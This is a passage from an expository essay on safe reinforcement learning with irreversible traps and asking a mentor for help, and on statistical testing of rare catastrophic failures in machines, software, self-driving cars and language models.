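Plaut and colleagues left open whether a learner that cannot restart, and whose actions can be irreversible, could earn high rewards as well as avoid catastrophe while asking for help ever more rarely. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that it can, under similar assumptions. They define regret as the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's when both start in the same state and each follows its own path, so the loss from entering a trap counts in full.

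They build the learner in stages. They start with any standard algorithm that predicts the mentor's actions and receives the right answer after every step. If it receives the answer at only about k of the T steps, chosen at random, the bound on its mistakes is the bound for k steps multiplied by T/k. Adding the search for a nearby answer keeps the harm from each mistake small. In the last stage, they leave the algorithm unchanged and prove that a learner guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this way also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor.

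To see why, suppose the mentor and the learner start in the same state and share the same random draws. They stay in the same state as long as they choose the same actions. When the learner makes a mistake, it takes an action that the mentor chose in a nearby state. By local generalization, applied here to next-state probabilities, the chance that the mistake separates them is at most L times the distance between the current state and that nearby one. Separation reduces the learner's reward by at most T units, and each mistake can reduce it by one more unit at the step where it happens.

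With one dimension, L = 1 and a million steps, the learner makes about 32 mistakes, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Each mistake has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of separating the learner from the mentor, so the total chance is at most about 3 per cent. The expected loss is about 32,000 units out of a possible million, and the learner asks about 32,000 questions. Both numbers grow like T^(3/4), so the average loss per step and the share of steps with a question go to zero as T grows, even though the environment may contain traps and the learner has no resets.

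With n dimensions, the exponent is (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). If ten numbers describe the situation, the share of steps on which the learner asks a question shrinks like T^(−1/22), so it takes about 10²² steps to fall to one in ten. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that data recorded before the learner starts could greatly reduce the number of questions.

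The learner must also observe the state fully, know the class of policies and measure distances between states correctly. Plaut and colleagues compare an X-ray showing a 3 mm spot with one showing a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, the mentor's answer for one spot may be wrong for the other. They reply that a good description of the situation would put a large distance between the two cases. The learner doesn't need to have this description, as long as it can tell how far the present state is from earlier ones.

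This reply requires the measure of distance to include some of the knowledge about danger. In the earlier example of a covered mine shaft, a rover that compares squares by position and appearance classifies the covered square as familiar, so it doesn't ask its mentor about that square, even if the mentor knows where the shaft is. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that they in effect assume a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which no one yet knows how to build.

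### An advisor whom the learner can outperform

In both of these models, the learner aims only to do as well as the mentor. Kosoy instead compares the learner with the best possible policy, which she can do because she assumes two things about the mentor, whom she calls the advisor. The advisor never takes an action that reduces the value obtainable in the long run, and in every state takes a long-run optimal action with probability above some ε. An advisor who picks safe actions at random can satisfy both conditions while earning much less than the best policy.

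Her learner has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing an environment and how the advisor behaves in it. The learner uses posterior sampling, acting on one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time. This was disastrous in the earlier example with a fast and a slow mode, but here the learner first checks whether the advisor might take the action under every hypothesis still on the list. If not, it delegates the step to the advisor and observes the advisor's action. It removes hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold.

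In that example, the hypothesis that the fast mode is harmless had a weight of 10 per cent, and the hypothesis that it is fatal had 90 per cent. Suppose the advisor uses a harmless fast mode one time in ven, and never uses a fatal one. When the learner draws the harmless hypothesis, the best action is the fast mode, but the learner delegates because the advisor would never take that action if the other hypothesis were true. If the advisor then uses the fast mode, this shows that it is harmless. If the advisor uses the slow mode 23 times in a row, the weight of the harmless hypothesis falls below 1 per cent. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the learner then drops that hypothesis and stays in slow mode.

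If the fast mode is harmless, the advisor has about a 9 per cent chance of choosing the slow mode 23 times in a row, so the learner might give up the fast mode by mistake. A threshold of one in 10,000 reduces this chance to about 0.1 per cent but requires up to 67 delegated steps.

With a discount factor γ, Kosoy's bound on total regret is of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4), and the number of delegated steps is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If 1 − γ is one in a million, the learner looks about a million steps ahead, and these come to about 32,000 units of reward and 32 delegated steps. Both figures must then be multiplied by factors that depend on the hypotheses and can be large. For example, ten times as many hypotheses raise the regret bound more than thirtyfold.

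Rarity affects this guarantee in two ways. First, the advisor must refuse the fast mode even if each use has only a one in a trillion chance of destroying the machine, because the long-run value still falls. Second, the theorem applies only if γ is so close to 1 that the best long-run policy is also best under discounting. For the fast and slow modes, this means 1 − γ must be smaller than about p. The list of hypotheses is finite, so it contains a smallest positive risk, and the designer must choose γ close enough to 1 for that risk to matter.

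The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, and Kosoy gives a counterexample to extending it to arbitrary environments. The counterexample can be pictured as a workshop that makes one part a day, of type a or type b, until it commits to production, after which it can't go back. If it has made parts for 1,000 days, production also lasts 1,000 days, and each day of production earns a fraction of a unit equal to the share of parts that are the right type. The right type is a in one world and b in the other.

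The advisor commits at the best moment but chooses the type of each part by tossing a coin. One wrong part loses only about one unit, so the advisor never makes a serious mistake at any single step, and it makes the best choice half the time. But until the workshop commits, the two worlds look the same and the advisor behaves the same way in both. After that, the learner can no longer use what it finds out. Its earnings in the two worlds, as shares of the maximum, add up to at most 1, so it can't guarantee more than half the maximum. The advisor meets a condition on single actions, but the damage comes from hundreds of small errors that show only after the irreversible step.

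### Treating the unprecedented as fatal

Cohen and Hutter require neither finite states nor a measure of distance. Their agent starts with a countable list of possible environments, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights as it observes. At each step it selects environments in order of probability until their combined weight exceeds a share β of the total, such as 95 per cent. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those environments.

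Such pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so a mentor does the exploring. To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent samples a possible environment and a possible mentor policy according to their weights, and calculates how well that policy would do in that environment. It asks the mentor when the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or when every policy available to it has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking goes to zero, and that in the limit the agent's policy is at least as good as the mentor's.

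Their safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be any event that a program can recognise from the history and the agent's next action, within time and memory limits set by the designer. For every such event, the list contains a copy of the true environment that is identical until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Before E happens, both versions predict the same observations, so experience does not change the ratio of their weights.

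This is the same indistinguishability that prevents a clean record from ruling out a trap. Here it protects the agent, because a clean record can't rule out the imagined disaster either. If β is high enough, the altered copy stays among the environments the agent considers, and any plan to cause E at once has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or asks the mentor. The probability that it ever causes E for the first time by its own choice is at most

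(1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the prior weight of the true environment and c is the weight of the altered copy relative to it. The proof also has to show that the true environment is unlikely to lose much of its weight along the way. The chance that its weight ever falls to a k-th of the initial value is at most 1/k.

The designer doesn't have to describe the disaster or even think of it, but β has to be close enough to 1 to guard against it. If w and c are both one in 1,000, keeping the probability below 1 per cent requires a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true environment gains weight. If its weight rises to one half, a β of 0.999995 is enough. For any fixed β, however, some events are so complicated that c is too small for the bound to limit their probability.

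The agent avoids harmless novelties as well as harmful ones until the mentor has set a precedent. It can still improve on the mentor. If heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives one half and the mentor tosses a fair coin, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. But the guarantee about reward compares the agent with the mentor only from the agent's current situation onwards, so it would also hold for an agent that had already destroyed itself. Only the result about unprecedented events can protect against that. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal, since the calculations are intractable unless the list of environments is very simple.

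### When the mentor does not know either

All these guarantees depend on what the mentor does, and the mentor may be as ignorant of a rare transition as the learner. If the mentor uses the fast mode in both A and B, its answers are the same in both environments, and the learner can discover the danger only by having the accident. A learner that copies the mentor exactly has zero regret relative to the mentor, even though in B both eventually destroy the machine.

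A learner may also act far more often than its mentor ever did. Suppose a surgeon has performed 10,000 operations with a technique that causes a fatal complication once in 100,000 operations. There is about a 90 per cent chance that she has never seen the complication. If copies of a system that learned from her perform ten million operations, about 100 patients will die of it. Kosoy remarks that people already have the knowledge needed for any task they can accomplish. This is convincing for dangers that appear at the scale of human experience, but less so for a danger so rare that no one has performed the task often enough to encounter it.

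An uninformed advisor can even make Kosoy's learner more confident than its own record would. Every hypothesis on the list assumes that the advisor never takes an action that could lead into a trap. If the advisor uses the fast mode once, unaware of a one-in-a-million risk, the learner discards every hypothesis under which the fast mode is dangerous, including the true one. The learner treats the advisor's choice as proof that the mode is safe, even though a single harmless run is almost no evidence about such a small risk.

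Plaut and colleagues answer that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application". They add that their bounds remain informative when the mentor is imperfect. If the mentor runs a one-in-a-million risk at each of a million steps, the mentor has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving, and a learner with a regret of 0.01 has about a 36 per cent chance. Requiring such a mentor is a sensible rule for deciding when to use the learner, but someone still has to establish that the mentor is safe, and a clean record is not enough to show that.

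Cohen and Hutter's work suggests a partial answer, because a mentor can avoid a danger without knowing about it. They warn that a supervisor who monitors the learner and intervenes may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the supervisor would never carry it out. Their mentor only has to act, not judge the learner's actions. An operator who lets the machine cool after every shift, because her teacher did, may be preventing a rare failure that neither of them has heard of. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take approaches 1, provided a program can recognise such actions within the set limits. The agent then benefits from the operator's habit even though no one can explain it.

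The remaining danger is in what the mentor does routinely. Once the mentor has used the fast mode, its use has a precedent, and the guarantee no longer prevents the agent from using it too. Plaut and colleagues propose, as future work, that a learner without a mentor could learn from bad experiences short of catastrophe, as someone may become more careful about food after serious food poisoning. That could reveal a danger nobody knows about if near misses are more common than disasters, but the trap in environment B produces no near misses.

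## Limited risk over a limited period of use

Few machines have to last forever, so a user may only need the risk of catastrophe to be at most r over the next T uses. A long enough record without a catastrophe can support that guarantee, even without a mentor or a known minimum transition probability.

Suppose an action has been harmless in N independent trials. A large p would make such a record unlikely, so we can rule out every p that gives it a chance below 5 per cent. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives

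p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100,000 clean trials, p is below about 3 in 100,000 at 95 per cent confidence. This means that, whatever p is, at most one test in 20 ends with a bound that is too low. It does not mean that this particular p has a 95 per cent probability of being below the bound, which would depend on how plausible each value of p was before the test.

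If p is at the bound, another 100,000 uses carry a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe, and another 1,000 carry about a 3 per cent chance. To keep the risk at the bound down to r over T uses, the test must be longer than the period of use by a factor of

N/T = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r).

| Risk accepted over the whole period | Clean trials needed for each later use |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 |
| 10% | 28 |
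| 1% | 298 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |

Testing alone can justify only a period of use much shorter than the test. Keeping the total risk to 1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a catastrophe for ten uses, and about three billion for ten million uses.

The 3 per cent for 1,000 uses and the earlier 0.4 per cent apply to the same record and the same later use, but they measure different risks. The 0.4 per cent is the chance, before testing starts, that a machine will pass the test and then be lost. Someone setting a rule for many machines can reasonably use that figure. The owner of one machine that has already passed needs the 3 per cent, which is based on how high p could still be.

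T has to cover the whole period of use, including any renewals of the permission, because the risk accumulates. After 1,000 more clean uses, the record has 101,000 trials, enough to permit another 1,010 uses at the same risk. But 232 such renewals add up to about 900,000 uses. If p is one in a million, the chance that the machine has been wrecked by then is about 59 per cent.

### Ultra-reliable systems

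Aircraft designers often work to a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. That implies roughly 100 million hours of operation. According to the table above, the matching test would take about 2.8 billion hours without failure, or more than 300,000 years on a single computer.

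*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. One copy under test would take 1,141,550 years on average to fail. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but the testers would then have only one failure on which to base their estimate. Butler and Finelli add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

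The amount of testing needed depends on how many inputs the system receives in use, so a system that receives few is easier to test. If each test takes a tenth of a second and the real system receives one input a day, the same calculation gives 1.32 years of testing. The earlier figure of a million years is for a flight control system, which receives ten or more inputs per second.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation. For an observer who starts in a certain kind of complete ignorance, the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ clean hours is

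t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The system thus has a 50 per cent chance of failing within the time it has already lasted, counted from now, and about a 1 per cent chance of failing within a hundredth of that time. The rule of three puts these chances at 95 per cent and 3 per cent because it uses the highest p that the test has not ruled out. On either calculation, a billion hours of expected service require roughly a billion hours of testing. Littlewood and Strigini also show that an observer who wants a median life of a million hours, but will test for only 1,000, must essentially believe in the million hours before testing starts.

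A limit on the rate of accidents is easier to test than a limit on their total number. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, whose rate in the United States in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 95 per cent confidence, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to do this.

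Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, so this test covers a tiny fraction of the distance the cars might drive. It is enough only because the standard allows deaths in proportion to distance, which comes to about 32,700 in a year of American driving. To show even a 50 per cent chance of a whole year without a death, the cars would need to drive about 13 trillion test miles without one.

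Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, this excludes only rates above about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. Real fleets will have some fatal crashes, which makes the test longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a death rate like that of human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent. A fleet 20 per cent safer than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the improvement.

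### Unchanged conditions

All these figures assume independent trials with the same chance of failure in testing and in use. Butler and Finelli point out that if the chance varies during a mission, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment, which takes even longer. Littlewood and Strigini add that the test inputs must be statistically representative of real ones. An operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and nobody knows how to predict its reliability at one site from its record at the other.

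Engineers may introduce a new fault when they correct an old one, so an earlier record of running without failure no longer fully applies to the repaired version. Even if every repair works, reliability improves more slowly as testing continues, because the faults that cause failures most often are removed first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 during testing, while the ratio of total test time to that estimate rose from 22 to 70. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

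According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The recommendation still makes sense because a test that cannot establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours can expose a rate of one in a thousand hours.

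### Testing whole runs

The rule of three also applies to whole runs. Ruling out hidden transitions everywhere took thousands of samples of every state-action pair. If the policy and the length of a run are fixed, about 3,000 runs without a catastrophe are enough to show at 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 ends in catastrophe, however many states there are. Many rare transitions may remain undiscovered, but together they pose little risk in runs of that length under that policy, though another policy would need its own test.

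*Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies* (Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz, 2023) uses sampled runs to find a small set of states that a given policy rarely leaves. The set's escape probability is the chance that a run of H steps visits any state outside it. A manufacturer could check a robot arm thoroughly in those states and call an operator whenever the arm leaves them.

Finding the smallest set with a given escape probability is NP-hard, even for someone who knows every transition probability. The algorithm of Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz finds a set slightly more than twice as large as the smallest one, with slightly more than twice the permitted escape probability. It builds the set by adding the states of sampled runs, favouring runs that add few new states. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in the size of the smallest set, the required accuracy and H, and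 doesn't depend on a minimum transition probability.

Anyone who builds a set of states from recorded runs should measure its escape probability on new runs. Suppose each run ends in one of a million equally likely states. After 1,000 runs, no run has left the set of all states seen so far, but about 99.9 per cent of future runs will.

A low escape probability limits the risk over a known number of runs, but it may not provide a warning. In environment B, the first state outside the set can be the trap, in which case the operator's call comes too late.

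### Making a simulator fail more often

Testers can use a simulator to make failures more common, then correct the risk estimate to account for the change. Suppose a simulated machine has two seals that each fail independently in one run in 1,000, and the machine breaks down permanently only if both fail in the same run. The risk of a breakdown is one in a million per run, so ordinary simulation would need about a million runs, on average, to show one.

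The testers instead make each seal fail half the time, so that about 250 of 1,000 simulated runs end in a breakdown. They give each breakdown a weight, its true probability divided by its probability in the altered simulator:

(0.001 × 0.001) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.000004.

The estimated risk is the sum of the weights divided by the number of runs, here 250 × 0.000004 / 1,000, or one in a million. Its typical error is about 5.5 per cent. Ordinary simulation would need about 333 million runs for the same accuracy.

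This method, importance sampling, needs more than the generative model used in the earlier sections. If a sampler only returns next states, the testers can't change its internal draws or calculate the weights.

Simulation can find only the dangers that the simulator contains. Suppose it estimates that two seals fail together once in a million runs. If a fault outside the simulator also makes them fail together once in 100,000 runs, the real risk is 11 times the estimate, and more simulated runs will only make the wrong estimate more precise. Butler and Finelli describe a similar mistake of assuming that backup programs fail independently. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that two will fail together about once in ten billion hours. The true figure might be once in ten million hours, and a 100-year test would probably still show no joint failure. In an experiment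 by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence would predict.

Testers can also miss a danger inside the simulator if they don't make it more frequent. Suppose a power surge destroys the simulated machine once in 100,000 runs, and the testers alter only the seals. In 99 per cent of tests of 1,000 runs, no surge occurs and the estimate stays near one in a million. When a surge does occur in a run with sound seals, that run has a weight of about 4 and raises the estimate to about 0.4 per cent. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but wrong in almost every individual test.

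Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to language models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Language models sample their words at random, so a model may refuse a harmful request thousands of times before answering it. The researchers tested five models on 313 harmful requests. One model gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it always chose the most probable next word. With 10,000 random attempts at each request, it gave a harmful answer at least once to 74 per cent of them.

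The risk for each request was estimated by sampling from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighting the results to correct for the alteration. This method matched direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would produce no harmful answers 95 per cent of the time. The weights are exact because the model supplies the probability of every answer, whereas for a physical machine those probabilities would have to be estimated first. The comparison with direct sampling used 10,000 samples per request, so it can't check estimates far below one in 10,000.

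### Warnings that come in degrees

Sometimes a rare accident has a more common early stage. In the earlier example, the machine overheats in one run in 1,000, and one overheating in 1,000 wrecks it. A tester with a simulator that can restart from any saved state could use 10,000 runs to collect about ten overheated states, then continue 1,000 times from each. That would produce about ten wrecks from 20,000 runs in total, while ordinary simulation would need about ten million runs to produce as many. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method of this type, which multiplies the conditional probabilities of passing from one level of a risk score to the next.

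If testers cannot produce the accident, they can still measure how close each trial came to it and extrapolate. This is attractive for language models because the period of use is much longer than the test. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, note that events almost impossible to observe in testing will occur with non-negligible frequency once the public uses a model. After 1,000 test prompts without a failure, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent, which would mean up to three million failures in a billion prompts.

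Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, even if it has never produced one. They convert this probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a higher score. For many kinds of random quantity, the theory of extreme values predicts that log S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b, at the highest scores. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

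For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 typical prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and a straight-line extrapolation halves it again with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, giving 10⁻² for the riskiest of 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest of 100,000. One answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly have shown nothing wrong.

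Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. Forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts were wrong by a factor of 50 or more.

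This is much better than just counting failures, since such a test often has none. But ten scores are few to base a forecast on, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which prompts are in the test. They extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and their test prompts came from the same source as the later ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They based their risk score on the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models, with sizes from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about eight times as many, was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

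They trace such errors to two assumptions. The first is that the line stays straight beyond the test data. If it bends, the forecast can be too high or too low. The second is that the test isn't missing a rare kind of input. If it is, the forecast tends to be too low. For example, if one prompt in 100 million is of the dangerous kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion later prompts will contain about 100. When the scores on common prompts carry little information about the rare kind, no forecaster who sees only common prompts can do better.

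Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly divide a large training set into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, and train the model so that forecasts from the first are accurate for the second. This reduced the forecasts' squared error on new data by a factor of about 60 in a game about keeping a password secret, by a factor of 14 in a grid world with rare traps, and typically by a factor of 3.3 on the toxic prompts. The approach is promising for rare inputs that someone can put into the training set, but it can't correct a forecast for a kind of input that is also missing from the training set, unless the model happens to respond to that kind as it does to inputs in that set.

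### A danger without warnings

Suppose the machine's temperature averages 60 degrees across runs, with a standard deviation of 5, and reaching 100 degrees destroys it. If the temperatures follow a bell curve, the chance of reaching 100 degrees is below one in a quadrillion per run. An engineer could estimate this from a few thousand readings, provided the bell curve is still accurate at temperatures that far from the average.

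Suppose that a pin inside the machine also breaks once in a million runs, whatever the temperature. The temperature readings before the break are the same as in a machine with a sound pin, so any forecast based on them is also the same. The forecast may be exactly right about overheating, but it underestimates the risk to the machine by a factor of more than a billion. A more sensitive thermometer would not help. Someone would have to find a measurement that changes before the pin breaks, such as the width of a crack, and would need a reason to look for it.

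Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually has no measure of stress like the weight on a bridge, because its failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events. An engineer can load a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry and conclude that it will be safe under less, but a program can handle two nearly identical inputs correctly and fail on a third that lies between them.

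The only evidence in the record about the pin is the number of runs without a break. After 100,000 such runs, the risk per run could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 by the rule of three, no matter how reassuring the temperatures have been.
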